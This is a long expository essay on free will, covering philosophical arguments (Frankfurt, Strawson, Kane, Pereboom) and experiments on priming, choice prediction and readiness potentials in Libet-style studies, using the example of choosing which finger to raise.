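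Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that such arguments rest on mistaken assumptions about cases where one thing fixes another. A diet is separate from a drug, whereas a change in firing pattern is part of what makes up a change of intention. Gebharter and Sekatskaya instead propose that a brain state makes an intention probable without strictly fixing it, and they argue that this could block the objection. Woodward's reply seems more natural. Nobody can raise the temperature of a gas without changing how its molecules move, and it would be strange to conclude that temperature never causes anything. But the dispute is not over, since Jäger, in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, raises two objections to List and Menzies's account and doubts that they have refuted the exclusion principle even for causes that make a difference.

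### Responding to reasons

Even if your intention raised the finger, something may have been wrong with how you came to have the intention. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that an action is free if the mechanism behind it can recognise reasons for and against acting and adjust behaviour to them. To test your choice of finger, an experimenter could offer you $100 to raise your right thumb instead, or warn you that your left hand is under a low shelf. If you would have changed fingers, your decision-making was responsive to reasons. Someone with an irresistible urge to raise the left index finger would raise it anyway.

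This is a compatibilist account, because a mechanism could respond reliably to reasons even if earlier events determined every response. It doesn't require that the agent could have done otherwise in the strict sense.

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that responsibility does not require alternatives. In his example, Black wants Jones to do something and is ready to make him do it if Jones is about to decide otherwise. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never interferes. Jones could not have avoided doing it, but Frankfurt held that he is as responsible as he would have been without Black. In the finger case, a device in your brain could play Black's role, making you pick the left index finger if you were about to pick another. You pick it yourself, so the device stays idle. For Fischer and Ravizza, responsibility depends on how your own decision-making would have responded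 to reasons if the device were absent.

Several libertarians, including Robert Kane, asked how the device could predict which finger you would pick. If an earlier sign guaranteed your choice, then earlier events settle your choice in the example, which libertarians think is enough to make it unfree. If no sign guaranteed it, you could at least have started to pick another finger before the device reacted. Defenders of Frankfurt have designed more complicated devices to avoid this problem, and philosophers still disagree about whether any of them succeeds.

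Frankfurt's example also raises a difficulty for difference-making. Suppose the idle device would have lifted your finger directly if you had not intended to raise it. The finger would have gone up either way, so by the simple test your intention made no difference, though it clearly caused the movement. List and Menzies set aside cases with a backup cause, which they say need a more sophisticated analysis.

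### Strawson's regress and Kane's answer

Galen Strawson argued that nobody can be ultimately responsible for anything, whether or not earlier events settle what people do. You act as you do because of the way you are, so to be ultimately responsible for an action, you would have to be responsible for the way you are, at least in the respects that led to it. For that, you would have to have chosen to be that way, on the basis of preferences you already had. You would then have to be responsible for those preferences, and so on back to a time before you could choose anything.

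Suppose you raised your left index finger because you wanted to look unpredictable. You may once have decided to become less predictable, perhaps because you admired people who surprised you. You didn't decide to admire them, or if you did, you had some reason for that too. You are also no more responsible for a preference that arose at random than for one you inherited.

A compatibilist can accept every step of Strawson's argument up to the conclusion but deny that ordinary responsibility requires creating oneself. A cook is responsible for a bad soup even if she salted it badly because of taste buds she didn't choose. Strawson meant a stronger kind of responsibility, one that would make it just to reward people in heaven and punish them in hell. His argument doesn't imply that your intention failed to raise your finger, so it doesn't count against your being the author of the movement.

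Kane agreed with Strawson that free will requires people to be an ultimate source of what they are, but he thought that the regress can stop at what he called self-forming actions, which people perform when they are torn between two courses. His example was a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting who sees someone being attacked in an alley. According to Kane, she is trying both to help and to get to her meeting, and the conflict makes the processes in her brain indeterminate, so that nothing beforehand settles which effort will succeed. Whichever succeeds, she will have done something she was trying to do, for her own reason. Choices like this gradually form her character, and her later actions can be free even if that character determines them.

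Critics say that this leaves the outcome to luck. Two such women could be identical in every respect up to the moment of choice, yet one stops to help and the other walks on. Nothing about their characters, reasons or efforts would explain the difference. Kane answered that chance doesn't always remove responsibility. If an angry man brings his arm down on a glass table, and chance determines whether the blow is hard enough to break it, he is still responsible if the table breaks. This is a good reply to the claim that chance always excuses, but the man was trying only to break the table. The businesswoman was trying both to stop and to walk on, and it is less clear that she controlled which she did. Kane's theory also requires the right kind of indeterminacy in the brain, and the feeling of being torn may not be evidence of it.

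### Manipulation and the primed agent

Derk Pereboom tried to show that compatibilist conditions are not enough for freedom by describing people who meet them and still seem unfree. Professor Plum decides to murder Ms White for selfish reasons. He acts in character, he endorses the desire he acts on, he is moderately responsive to reasons, and he is able to understand moral reasons and control his behaviour by them. Buckareff sets out Pereboom's four versions of the story:

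- Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to deliberate, which makes his reasoning selfish enough to ensure that he decides to kill her.
- Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, but do not intervene afterwards.
- Plum's home and community trained him to reason in this way.
- Plum is an ordinary person in a world where earlier events settle everything.

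Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum is not responsible when the scientists press the button. He then argues that no difference between one version and the next could explain why Plum would become responsible, so Plum is not responsible in the ordinary version either. In all four versions, factors beyond Plum's control determine what he decides.

A primed person would fit easily into this series. Suppose that an experimenter slips the word "index" into the conversation, and that this word, along with everything else about you at the time, settles that you will raise an index finger. You notice nothing and say that you chose freely. If the experimenter has taken away your freedom, Pereboom could ask whether it matters that she did it on purpose. You might have overheard the same word from a passer-by, with the same effect. And if overheard words take away your freedom, so perhaps does every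 other influence that you didn't choose. (Real primes at most make a response more likely, and how much more likely is a matter for experiments.)

Some compatibilists reply that Plum is free and responsible even when the scientists press the button, because he meets every condition that matters. Others say the manipulation makes a relevant difference. Buckareff takes the second view and goes further than most, arguing that Plum does not even act intentionally in the button case. He compares Plum to the man in Peacocke's example because in both cases the process runs through the intention of someone who can ensure the result, whereas ordinary causes, such as genes or the weather, have no intentions.

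The comparison is questionable because Peacocke's neurophysiologist intervenes between an intention and a movement, while Plum's manipulators press the button before he has decided to kill anyone. Buckareff treats making up one's mind as a single long action that starts with an intention to settle what to do, so he can say that the manipulators interfere with one of Plum's actions. Pereboom raises a different objection to replies of this kind. He imagines that a machine that came into existence by chance manipulates Plum in exactly the same way. Plum seems no more responsible than before, even though nobody intended the manipulation.

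In any case, Buckareff's argument would not extend to most priming. An experimenter who says "index" can't ensure that you will raise an index finger, and she leaves you to form your own intention and carry it out.

### Whether a prime bypasses your reasons

A compatibilist needs some other way to distinguish a prime from ordinary influence, and the obvious candidate is that a prime bypasses a person's reasoning. If a friend tells you to use your right hand because your left is injured, she gives you a reason you can weigh and reject. The word "index" is not a reason to raise your index finger, and if it affects you, it does so without your considering it.

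There is some evidence that people care about this difference. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes studies in which Nahmias and colleagues told participants about agents whose decisions were fully caused. A strong majority judged the agents free and responsible when the causes were the agents' own mental states, but fewer than 20% judged them free or responsible when the causes were events in the brain. Nahmias and colleagues think that people take a neural explanation to mean that a person's thoughts had no effect. Other researchers have argued that people first judge the agents unfree and then infer that the agents' thoughts had no effect, so it remains uncertain why the judgments differ.

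A prime can influence a choice without making the person unresponsive to reasons. Suppose you hear the word "index" and are about to raise your left index finger when someone offers you $100 to raise your thumb. If you raise your thumb, the prime influenced you only while you had no reason to prefer one finger over another. If you raise your index finger anyway, and regret losing the money, the prime has overridden your reasons. The two primes would threaten agency in very different ways, even if you noticed neither one's influence.

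Another test is whether you would object to the influence if you learned of it. If a stray word made you give $1,000 to the charity you had rated lower, you would have good grounds to object, because the donation went against your own judgment. But you probably wouldn't mind if a stray word made you raise your left index finger, because you had no reason to prefer another finger.

Some philosophers, including Adina Roskies, doubt that arbitrary movements are good models of free action. Your reasons explain why you raised a finger at all, but you had no reason to pick the left index finger over another. Nor did the pick involve the inner conflict that Kane thinks a self-forming action requires. A prime that can change such a pick may be unable to change a decision that matters to the person. To support the general claim that reasons don't influence choices, an experimenter would have to show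 that primes can also make people choose against reasons they already have.

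## How well past choices and priming predict a free choice

The bystander explained why you raised your left index finger partly by the word "finger" and partly by your habit of alternating hands. If such causes determine the choice, an observer who knows them should be able to predict which finger you will raise. Researchers have tested this with simpler choices, usually between two keys, where random guessing is right half the time.

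### Machines that guess the next choice

In the 1950s David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon built machines at Bell Laboratories that played matching pennies against colleagues. In this game two players secretly pick heads or tails, and one wins if the picks match while the other wins if they differ. Nobody can gain an advantage over a player who tosses a fair coin, but people who make up their own sequences fall into patterns. In *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (1956), Hagelbarger suggested that telephone companies might want machines that adjust to their surroundings, because customers' needs keep changing.

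*On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) describes how Shannon's machine worked. It used three facts about its opponent: whether she won the round before last, whether she then repeated or changed her pick, and whether she won the last round. These give eight possible situations, and for each one the machine stored whether she had repeated or changed her pick the last two times she was in it. If she had done the same thing both times, the machine predicted that she would do it again. Otherwise it picked at random. For example, if she won, changed her pick and lost, and had changed again the last two times this happened, the machine predicted another change.

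The machine had only 16 bits of memory, two for each of eight situations. It still beat everyone who played it, according to a South China Morning Post review of a book by William Poundstone. But guessing right only slightly more than half the time is enough to win a long game, so we can't tell from the machine's record how predictable its opponents were.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson did report a success rate. He wrote a program that asked people to keep pressing either of two keys and tried to predict each press. A program of this kind counts what has followed each short pattern in the past. Suppose you have pressed

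L R R L R R L L R R L R

Your last two presses were L R. The three earlier times you pressed L R, your next press was R, so the program predicts R. This is weak evidence, since three tosses of a fair coin all come out the same a quarter of the time. The counts are more reliable after a few hundred presses.

In *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, Aaronson said that it is easy to write a program that correctly predicts which of two keys a person will press next about 70% of the time. Most people alternate between the keys too often to be random. When he challenged people to beat his own program, it predicted between 70% and 80% of their presses. Aaronson couldn't beat it himself, although he knew exactly how it worked. It was right exactly 50% of the time for one student, who said that he "just used his free will".

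The student's classmates could have said the same, although the program predicted most of their presses. A coin has no will, and it would also have scored 50%. The student's score shows only that his presses had no pattern the program could use.

Aaronson was recalling a classroom demonstration. A later study with recorded data found people somewhat harder to predict. Bocharov, Freedman and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting human-generated bitstreams using classical and quantum models*, asked 34 volunteers for strings of 1,000 zeros and ones, as random as they could make them. The best programs predicted about 64% of the digits. For a handful of people, no program did better than a coin toss. Other volunteers played against a predictor and could see how much they were winning or losing, but their sequences were hardly different. The programs did best when they used only the last three or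 four choices, and using the last seven made some of them worse.

### Spontaneous button presses

The volunteers in these studies were trying to be unpredictable. Laboratory studies of free choice usually give people the vaguer task of pressing whichever button they like. Lages and Jaworska (2012), in *How Predictable are “Spontaneous Decisions” and “Hidden Intentions”?*, trained a simple classifier on people's previous responses in such tasks. It predicted their next choices about as well as other researchers had predicted choices from brain scans.

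In *Sequential dependencies between trials in free choice tasks*, Allefeld, Soon and colleagues (2013) analysed choices from their own brain-scan experiments, made by 12 people who had pressed a left or right button and 17 who had decided whether to add or subtract numbers. They used an even simpler rule than Aaronson's, predicting whatever had most often followed the previous choice. The rule was right 64% of the time for the buttons and 62% for the arithmetic, mainly because people tended to alternate, as the bystander thought. Those with buttons changed sides about 65% of the time, and 11 of the 12 switched more often than they repeated themselves.

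It is less clear whether this is a habit. Someone who remembers pressing left may press right because the experimenter asked her to use both options equally. Her previous press would then predict her next one because she was carrying out an intention, which she might be able to report.

The rule's accuracy also varied a great deal between people. It predicted 75% of one person's button presses but only 36% of another's, which is worse than guessing. A preference for one hand can also help the observer predict choices, but the brain-scan studies could not show how much, because the experimenters had selected people who used both options about equally. *Sensorimotor faculties bias choice behavior* describes an experiment without this restriction. When people could press either key, right-handers pressed the right one 61.1% of the time and left-handers 45.2%.

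A success rate of 64% still leaves a lot of uncertainty about each choice. Allefeld and colleagues measured this uncertainty as entropy, the average amount of information that each new choice provides. A fair coin provides one bit per toss, and a perfectly predictable sequence provides none. The participants' choices provided about 0.95 bits each, even to someone who knew the previous two. A coin weighted to land heads 64% of the time provides a similar amount, 0.94 bits. An observer can make money by betting on heads, but she is nearly as unsure about the next toss as with a fair coin.

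### Arrows that people do not see

Predicting a choice from earlier ones doesn't establish what causes it, because one press may predict the next without influencing it. In a priming experiment, the experimenter shows stimuli at random, so if people's choices shift with the stimulus, the stimulus caused the shift.

In the most famous study of hidden stimuli, the advertising expert James Vicary claimed in the late 1950s to have increased sales by flashing "drink coke" and "eat popcorn" during films for a third of a millisecond at a time. He later admitted that he had made the study up, as Kiesel, Wagener and colleagues (2006) recount in *Unconscious manipulation of free choice in humans*. Real experiments use masking, in which the experimenter briefly shows a prime and then replaces it with another pattern before people can make it out.

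Friederike Schlaghecken and Martin Eimer used this method on free choices in 2004. On some trials, people saw arrows pointing left or right and had to press the matching key. On others, they saw arrows pointing both ways and could press either key. A masked arrow, the prime, came before each signal. If the signal followed the prime after 16 milliseconds, people tended to choose the key the prime pointed to. If it followed after 166 milliseconds, they tended to choose the other key. Researchers disagree about the reversal, which may have come from the way these particular primes and masks interact.

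Kiesel and colleagues therefore tried other stimuli. They taught 20 people to press the left key for a 4 and the right key for a 6, and to choose freely when they saw a 0. On every trial, random letters appeared for 71 milliseconds, then a 4 or a 6 for 29 milliseconds, then more letters for 71 milliseconds, and finally the digit people had to respond to. In the free trials, people chose the key that matched the hidden digit 54.5% of the time. The shift was larger in a second experiment, which used hidden arrows shown for 14 milliseconds, but people still chose the primed key in at most 60% of the free trials.

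Such a small shift could arise because the prime determines the choice on about 9 trials in 100 and has no effect on the rest, which people would split evenly between the keys. Or the prime might influence every choice slightly. The second experiment supports the second explanation, because the prime had an effect even when people chose against it. People whose brain activity the experimenters recorded took 413 milliseconds on average to choose the key that the prime did not favour, compared with 380 for the primed key, and the recordings also indicated that the prime had slowed them down when they chose the other key.

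Mattler and Palmer, in *Time course of free-choice priming effects explained by a simple accumulator model* (2012), explain such results without a separate mechanism for free choices. In their model, activation builds up for each possible response, and the person makes whichever response reaches a threshold first. A prime gives one response a head start. If a visible arrow then points the other way, its much stronger input usually overcomes that head start. In a free trial, nothing on the screen then favours either key, so a small head start is more likely to determine the response. In three experiments, priming had the same time course in free trials as in instructed ones, as one would expect if both involve the same process.

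Practice can strengthen the effect of priming on free choices. Dai, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing free choice masked priming via switch trials during repeated practice*, had 15 people complete four training sessions with arrows hidden for 17 milliseconds. Their choices matched the prime 58.8% of the time in the first session and 64.4% in the last. This increase occurred in the group with half free and half instructed trials, but training made no clear difference in groups with 10% or 90% free trials.

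Priming in general seems to depend on the instructed trials. Dai and colleagues note that Schlaghecken and Eimer found no priming when every trial was free. Klapp and Haas (2005), in *Nonconscious Influence of Masked Stimuli on Response Selection*, found the same for both spoken responses and key presses. Masked arrows influenced free choices only when those choices were mixed with trials on which visible arrows indicated which response to make. A masked arrow apparently affects the choice only while the person is using arrows as instructions to press keys. This makes the experiments harder to apply to the bystander's claim, because you had not spent an hour raising an index finger every time somebody said "finger".

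Unseen primes can also alter the feeling of control. In an experiment by Dorit Wenke, Stephen Fleming and Patrick Haggard (2010), each key press made a colour appear, and people felt more control over the colour when the press matched a hidden prime.

### Testing whether people were unaware

These results matter more for introspection if people didn't see the primes. To check this, Kiesel and colleagues told people about the hidden digits after their first experiment and asked them to detect the digits in 128 further trials. People reported a 4 or a 6 on 57.6% of the trials that contained one and on 48.1% of the trials that contained a 0, so they could detect the digits slightly better than chance. Those who detected them better did not show reliably more priming, but with only 20 people the experimenters could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

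Dai and colleagues have stronger evidence. They used the same displays as in the main task and asked whether each hidden arrow had pointed left, right or neither way. Their 60 participants were right 33.2% of the time before training and 32.5% afterwards, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Priming increased in that experiment without any sign that people had learned to see the arrows.

In *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), Ben Newell and David Shanks argued that researchers often test awareness badly. They said a good test must be reliable, ask about the information that actually affected the choice, ask before people forget it, and give them a fair chance to show what they know. If an experimenter flashes an arrow and asks you half an hour later whether anything influenced you, you might say no because you never saw the arrow, because you forgot it, or because you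 didn't think a faint impression was worth mentioning. They concluded that the evidence for unconscious influences on decisions was much weaker than many psychologists supposed.

### Words and walking speed

A hidden arrow can shift the choice of a key, but psychologists have made larger claims about priming. In 1996 John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows asked students to make sentences out of scrambled words, which for some students included words associated with old age, such as "wrinkle" and "Florida". Somebody secretly timed the students as they left along a corridor. Those who had seen the words about old age took about 8.3 seconds to walk it, and the others about 7.3. This study is closer to the bystander's explanation than the masked arrows are, because the students could read every word but supposedly didn't realise that the words had affected them.

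Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the study in 2012 with 120 people and infrared sensors in place of a stopwatch, and found no difference in walking speed. In a second experiment, they led some experimenters to expect slow walking and others to expect fast walking. People who had read the words about old age walked more slowly only when the experimenter expected it. The experimenters may have unknowingly conveyed what they expected. This would still be an influence that people failed to notice, but it would come from the experimenters rather than the words.

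Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, disagree about how large such effects really are. In 2023 Dolores Albarracín and her colleagues combined 351 studies of how incidental primes affect behaviour. The average effect was 0.37 standard deviations, and it changed little when they adjusted for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results. With an effect of this size, a randomly chosen primed person would show more of the primed behaviour than a randomly chosen unprimed person about 60% of the time.

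Erik Mac Giolla and colleagues (2024) looked only at close replications of earlier priming studies and found 70. Twelve succeeded, all with at least one of the original researchers on the team. None of the 52 attempts by independent teams succeeded, and their average effect was almost exactly zero. Statistical corrections for publication bias rely on assumptions about unpublished failures, whereas a failed replication of a well-known study can usually be published. The close replications are therefore better evidence about famous results such as the walking study, but they don't show that every prime in Albarracín's larger and more varied collection was ineffective.

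Claims about other unconscious influences have also been challenged. Mudrik, Gur Arie and colleagues, in *Free will without consciousness?* (2022), cite two large studies, run in 23 and 36 laboratories with more than 5,000 people in total, that failed to show that using up self-control on one task leaves people with less of it for the next. A well-known study found that judges granted parole more often at the start of the day and after a meal break, supposedly because they were less hungry. But prisoners with lawyers tended to go first in each session, which could explain the difference just as well.

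### Which unconscious influences would threaten freedom

Even if all these findings were sound, they would not all matter equally for agency. Mudrik and colleagues, a group of philosophers and scientists, set the doubts aside and sorted the studies by what the experimenters had changed:

- how they presented the decision, as when people more often pick a snack from the middle of a display than the same snack from the side;
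- irrelevant information about the options, such as a defendant's race;
- the state of the person deciding, for instance when surgeons near the end of the day schedule fewer operations;
- whether the person was aware of something that bore on the decision, as with masked primes.

In most of the roughly 60 papers that Mudrik and colleagues examined, people knew about the influencing factor but not about its influence. A shopper can see that a snack is in the middle without realising that she picked it for that reason. You are in the same position if the word "finger" affected you, since you certainly heard it. Mudrik and colleagues consider this ignorance the main potential threat to freedom in the literature, because someone who doesn't know that something is influencing her can't easily correct for it.

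They do not think the threat has materialised. On their view, freedom depends on control and on responding to reasons, and people can have more or less of both. Hidden primes most strongly affect arbitrary choices, where there are no reasons to respond to. They affect decisions that people care about less, and the effects depend on circumstances. For example, a hidden brand name can make people more likely to choose that brand of drink, but only if they are thirsty.

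Mudrik and colleagues also say they would change their minds if an invisible prime made people choose against their own preferences in a decision that mattered to them, and people couldn't resist it even after learning about it. The same would be true if shoppers kept taking the middle product despite knowing about the bias and having a good reason to avoid it. None of the studies they review found such a result, and in one of them people overcame the priming once they knew about it.

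This standard would not satisfy Pereboom, whose manipulated Professor Plum also responds to reasons.

### Biased by, or fully explained by

A prime biases a choice when it makes one option more likely. The experiments support the claim that certain primes do this, but none comes close to fully explaining why you raised your left index finger rather than your right. A full explanation would have to show why, given everything that came before, you didn't raise the right one.

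At a match rate of 54.5%, about 545 of 1,000 free choices would match the hidden digit, and about 500 would have matched it anyway. If the prime never pushes anyone towards the other key, it made the difference in 45 of the 545 matching choices, or about 8%. Someone who said "you did that because of the prime" after every matching choice would be wrong more than nine times out of ten, even though the prime does influence people. The bystander makes the same kind of claim about one finger and one word.

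Knowing several weak influences may also add little or nothing to an observer's accuracy. Suppose that she can predict 64% of your presses from the previous one, and that a hidden prime independently matches 54.5% of them. When both point to the same key, she can be about 68% confident. When they disagree, she should still go with the previous press, with about 60% confidence. Since the prime never changes her guess, she is still right 64% of the time overall. This example involves only two keys, whereas you could raise any of ten fingers whenever you liked, and none of these experiments predicted anything so specific.

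A choice that an observer can't predict may still have causes. A computer's random-number generator can produce a sequence in which none of these programs would find a pattern, although its starting value fixes every digit. Your choice could likewise depend on thousands of small events in your nervous system that no observer has recorded. *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices* (Soon, Allefeld and colleagues, 2014) calls it "untenable" to suppose that choices arise from a break in the brain's causal processes. That may well be right, but the paper's reason is a general view of how brains work. Success rates of 62% and 64% are compatible with both that view and its denial.

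A choice can be predictable and still be the person's own. In the experiment by Maoz and colleagues, when the choice of charity mattered, people's earlier ratings predicted it better than any of the guessing programs or primes predicted key presses. Those people were predictable because they did what they had reason to do. Similarly, anyone who heard you agree to the request could have predicted that you would raise a finger, and you could have told them why.

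## Brain activity before a voluntary movement

Someone who says "I freely chose to raise this finger" is claiming, in part, that they decided to raise it before it began to move. Recordings of brain activity seem able to test this. In 1965 Hans Helmut Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke reported that a slow negative shift in voltage at the scalp starts a second or so before a voluntary movement. They called it the readiness potential. It is tiny compared with the brain's other electrical activity, so researchers usually average dozens of recordings, lined up at the moment of movement, to make it visible. Benjamin Libet, a neurophysiologist in San Francisco, wanted to know whether people are already aware of intending to move when the readiness potential starts.

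### Libet's clock

Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act in Relation to Onset of Cerebral Activity*, studied six right-handed students, though one of them provided little usable data. Each trial went as follows:

1. The student watched the centre of a screen while a spot of light circled a dial like the second hand of a clock, taking 2.56 seconds per lap.
2. She waited for one lap, then flexed her fingers or wrist whenever she felt like it. The experimenters asked her to let the urge appear by itself, without planning when to move.
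3. Electrodes on her forearm recorded when the muscle became active, and electrodes on her scalp recorded her brain activity.
4. A few seconds later she reported where the spot had been when she first became aware of wanting to move.

The experimenters averaged the scalp recordings over 40 movements at a time. When students said they had planned none of the 40, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the muscle became active. The students reported that their wish to move came about 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active, so the readiness potential began roughly 350 milliseconds before the reported wish. When they said they had planned some of the movements, this gap was about 800 milliseconds.

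To check how accurately people use such a clock, the experimenters gave the students weak pulses on the hand at unpredictable moments and asked when they felt them. On average, the students placed the pulses about 50 milliseconds too early. Correcting for this error would move the wish to about 150 milliseconds before the movement and make the gap slightly larger.

Libet and his colleagues concluded that the brain "decides" to start the movement, or at least to prepare it, before the person is aware of any decision. Haggard and Libet later reasoned that the conscious intention could have started the brain's preparations if it had come before the readiness potential. Since it came afterwards, they argued, it must be a consequence of brain activity and not the cause. But an intention that begins after the readiness potential could still help cause the movement, like a domino in the middle of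 a row. The argument also depends on the assumption that something like a decision takes place when the readiness potential begins, which the order of events alone doesn't show.

The result also doesn't contradict what people ordinarily mean by "I decided, and then it moved." They aren't claiming to have had the thought before any relevant neuron fired, and by Libet's own measurements, the students were aware of wanting to move before they moved. Three of the students said that a few movements had surprised them, with no wish beforehand, so people don't always claim a prior intention.

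*A meta-analysis of Libet-style experiments* (Braun, Wessler and Friese, 2021) pooled the results of similar studies and found much the same order of events. Although philosophers and lawyers have debated this result for four decades, only six studies had measured the gap between the start of the brain activity and the reported intention, and the combined estimate was very uncertain.

### Predictions from seconds before

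In 2008 Chun Siong Soon, John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues used a brain scanner to look for earlier brain activity. Fourteen people pressed a left or right button whenever they liked while letters changed on a screen, and reported which letter they had seen when they decided. A program used patterns of blood flow near the front of the brain to predict which button they would press. It was right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictive patterns appeared about seven seconds before the reported decision. Since blood flow lags behind neural activity, the neural activity may have begun as much as ten seconds before the decision.

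The brain signals predict the choice correctly only about six times in ten, so the ten-second lead is less alarming than it sounds beside a third of a second. In similar experiments, predictions based only on a person's previous button press were slightly more accurate, at 64%. Soon and colleagues argued in 2014 that the brain signals predict the next choice better than the previous one, so they may be more than a trace of the previous press. Even so, such an inaccurate signal looks more like a leaning towards one button than a decision to press it. It might in principle come from a firm decision that the scanner detected poorly, but the result gives no particular reason to think so.

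Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011), in *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex Predicts Volition*, recorded single neurons in 12 people with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. The patients did a version of Libet's task in which they pressed a key. In the last 400 milliseconds before the reported decision, 128 of 760 neurons in the middle part of the frontal lobes were firing faster or slower than they had earlier. One neuron's firing rate began to rise about 700 milliseconds before the reported decision, and went from 4 spikes a second to 12.

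Many of these neurons were in the supplementary motor area, which helps prepare movements and where electrical stimulation can produce an urge to move. Using recordings from 256 neurons there, a program could detect an approaching decision on single trials 700 milliseconds before the reported moment, with more than 80% accuracy (chance was again 50%). This is much more accurate than the predictions from scanner data, but the task was easier because the program only had to distinguish activity shortly before a decision from activity earlier in the trial, not predict which of two buttons the person would press.

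### How noise can look like preparation

Libet and his colleagues had considered the possibility that brain activity fluctuates randomly until it reaches a threshold, and that only then does the brain decide to move. They replied that something would still have to start pushing the activity towards the threshold when the readiness potential began. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, showed that nothing needs to start at that point. Their model has one main equation:

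dx = (I − kx) dt + noise

Here x is the level of activity in the system that triggers the movement. The constant I is a weak, steady push towards moving, present because the person knows she is supposed to move fairly soon. The leak, kx, reduces the activity in proportion to its level. The noise is random fluctuation. When x reaches a threshold, the person moves.

With the values that Schurger and colleagues used, I is 0.11 and k is 0.5, so the push and the leak balance when x is 0.11/0.5, or 0.22. The threshold is 0.298, so the push alone would never produce a movement, and a fluctuation has to raise x the rest of the way. The noise typically moves x about 0.1 above or below its resting level, so x usually reaches the threshold within several seconds. The fluctuations also fade slowly. Without further noise, half of a rise would remain after 1.4 seconds.

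If you run the model a thousand times and align the runs at the moment each one crosses the threshold, their average rises gradually towards the crossing. This happens because the runs must all have been close to the threshold shortly before they crossed it, while several seconds earlier they were scattered around the resting level. No decision started the rise in any single run. Similarly, if you recorded the wind outside a house and aligned the recordings at each moment a gust slammed the door, the average wind speed would rise before the slam without any preparation to slam the door.

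Schurger and colleagues repeated Libet's task with 16 people. They set the model's parameters to match how long people waited before moving. With the same parameters, the model accounted for 96% of the variation in the shape of the average readiness potential up to 150 milliseconds before the button press.

The experimenters also tested a new prediction. If activity drifts up and down all the time, it should sometimes be close to the threshold even when the person isn't planning to move. They interrupted participants with clicks at unpredictable times and asked them to press the button as fast as they could after each one. In the half-second before the click, the scalp voltage was more negative when participants then responded quickly than when they responded slowly. The participants couldn't have been preparing for the click, because they didn't know when it would come. The experimenters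 also left out trials on which participants said they had been about to move anyway.

The paper says that the readiness potential could reflect such fluctuations, but does not claim to prove that it does. Brain recordings become more alike from trial to trial as a self-initiated action approaches, and the model reproduces this only if its noise decreases before the action. So a process more orderly than noise of constant strength may precede the movement.

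If the model is right, it removes the main reason for thinking that your brain decided half a second before you knew. The decision to move now would happen when the threshold is crossed, perhaps 150 milliseconds before the press. People in this experiment said they felt the urge 152 milliseconds before the press on average, so their reports could be about right.

The model does not show that the conscious urge causes the movement. It doesn't include consciousness, and crossing the threshold might produce both the movement and the feeling of deciding, without the feeling having any effect. According to the model, you also contribute little to the exact timing. Agreeing to move soon brought the activity closer to the threshold, but your finger went up then, rather than half a second later, because of a fluctuation. The fluctuation is noise only in the sense that it was not aimed at producing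 the movement. It may be fully caused, so the model neither supports nor undermines the alternatives claim.

### Recordings that do not end in a movement

A test of whether the brain has committed to moving must include recordings that end without a movement as well as recordings that end with one. In *The time course of neural activity predictive of self-initiated movement* (Jeay-Bizot et al., 2026), 15 people looked at photographs of nature. In some trials they pressed a button when they wanted the next picture. In others the picture changed by itself after a similar delay. The average recordings showed the usual build-up of brain activity, starting about a second before the press. But a program trained to tell the two kinds of trial apart was not reliably better than chance until about 100 milliseconds before the press.

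The researchers then had the program compare the activity before a press with earlier activity in the same trial, as Fried and colleagues had done. It now seemed to detect the coming movement a second or more earlier. It had the same apparent success with simulated noise that contained no decision. When activity changes slowly, two moments far apart tend to differ, and lining up the recordings at the movement makes them differ in a consistent direction.

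This weakens the evidence for early decisions, but the scientists who reviewed the study had doubts about it. Failing to find an early difference in 15 people doesn't show that there is none, and the program's accuracy appeared to rise slightly before the last 100 milliseconds. The program is very good at detecting the large signals around a movement, but it may miss weak ones. The researchers who ran the study accept that single neurons might carry an early commitment that scalp recordings miss.

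Work with animals has provided some support for an early commitment. Mitelut, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report in *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice* that they could predict movements several seconds ahead. But they too compared activity before a movement with other activity from the same trials, so their result is open to the same objection. Jeay-Bizot (2026) concludes in a doctoral thesis, *From intention to action*, that neuroscientists have yet to show that a decision is present in the brain before the person is aware of it. The recent evidence favours gradual accumulation and a late commitment, though it hasn't ruled out an early one.

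### When the choice matters

The accumulator model suits a movement that could just as well happen now as later. If you have a reason to act, that reason should influence your decision more and random fluctuations should influence it less. In their charity experiment, Maoz and colleagues found the expected readiness potential when the charities would get the same amount whichever key people pressed, but it was largely absent when the press decided which charity got the money. They explained the difference with a model in which noise drives arbitrary decisions while people's preferences drive the others.

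The readiness potential, the signal that started the debate, may not appear when people choose for reasons. That makes it risky to draw conclusions about decisions such as whether to marry or commit murder from experiments in which people flex their wrists. Unconscious processes could still have shaped the important choices without producing a readiness potential, so its absence does not show that people made those choices consciously from start to finish.

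Raising any finger whenever you like is very close to what the students in Libet's experiments did, so his findings apply more directly to your case than to almost anything else people call a choice. But if the accumulator model is correct, they show how you came to move at one moment rather than another when you had no reason to prefer either.

### How people arrive at the reported moment

All comparisons with Libet's 200 milliseconds depend on people being able to say when they decided. William Banks and Eve Isham tested this in 2009 by misleading people about when they had moved. Participants pressed a button and heard a beep between 5 and 60 milliseconds later, which they took to mark the press. The later the beep, the later they said they had decided. At every delay except the shortest, they placed the decision after their muscles had begun to act. In a second experiment, people watched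 their own hand on video, and delaying the picture by 120 milliseconds led them to report deciding 44 milliseconds later.

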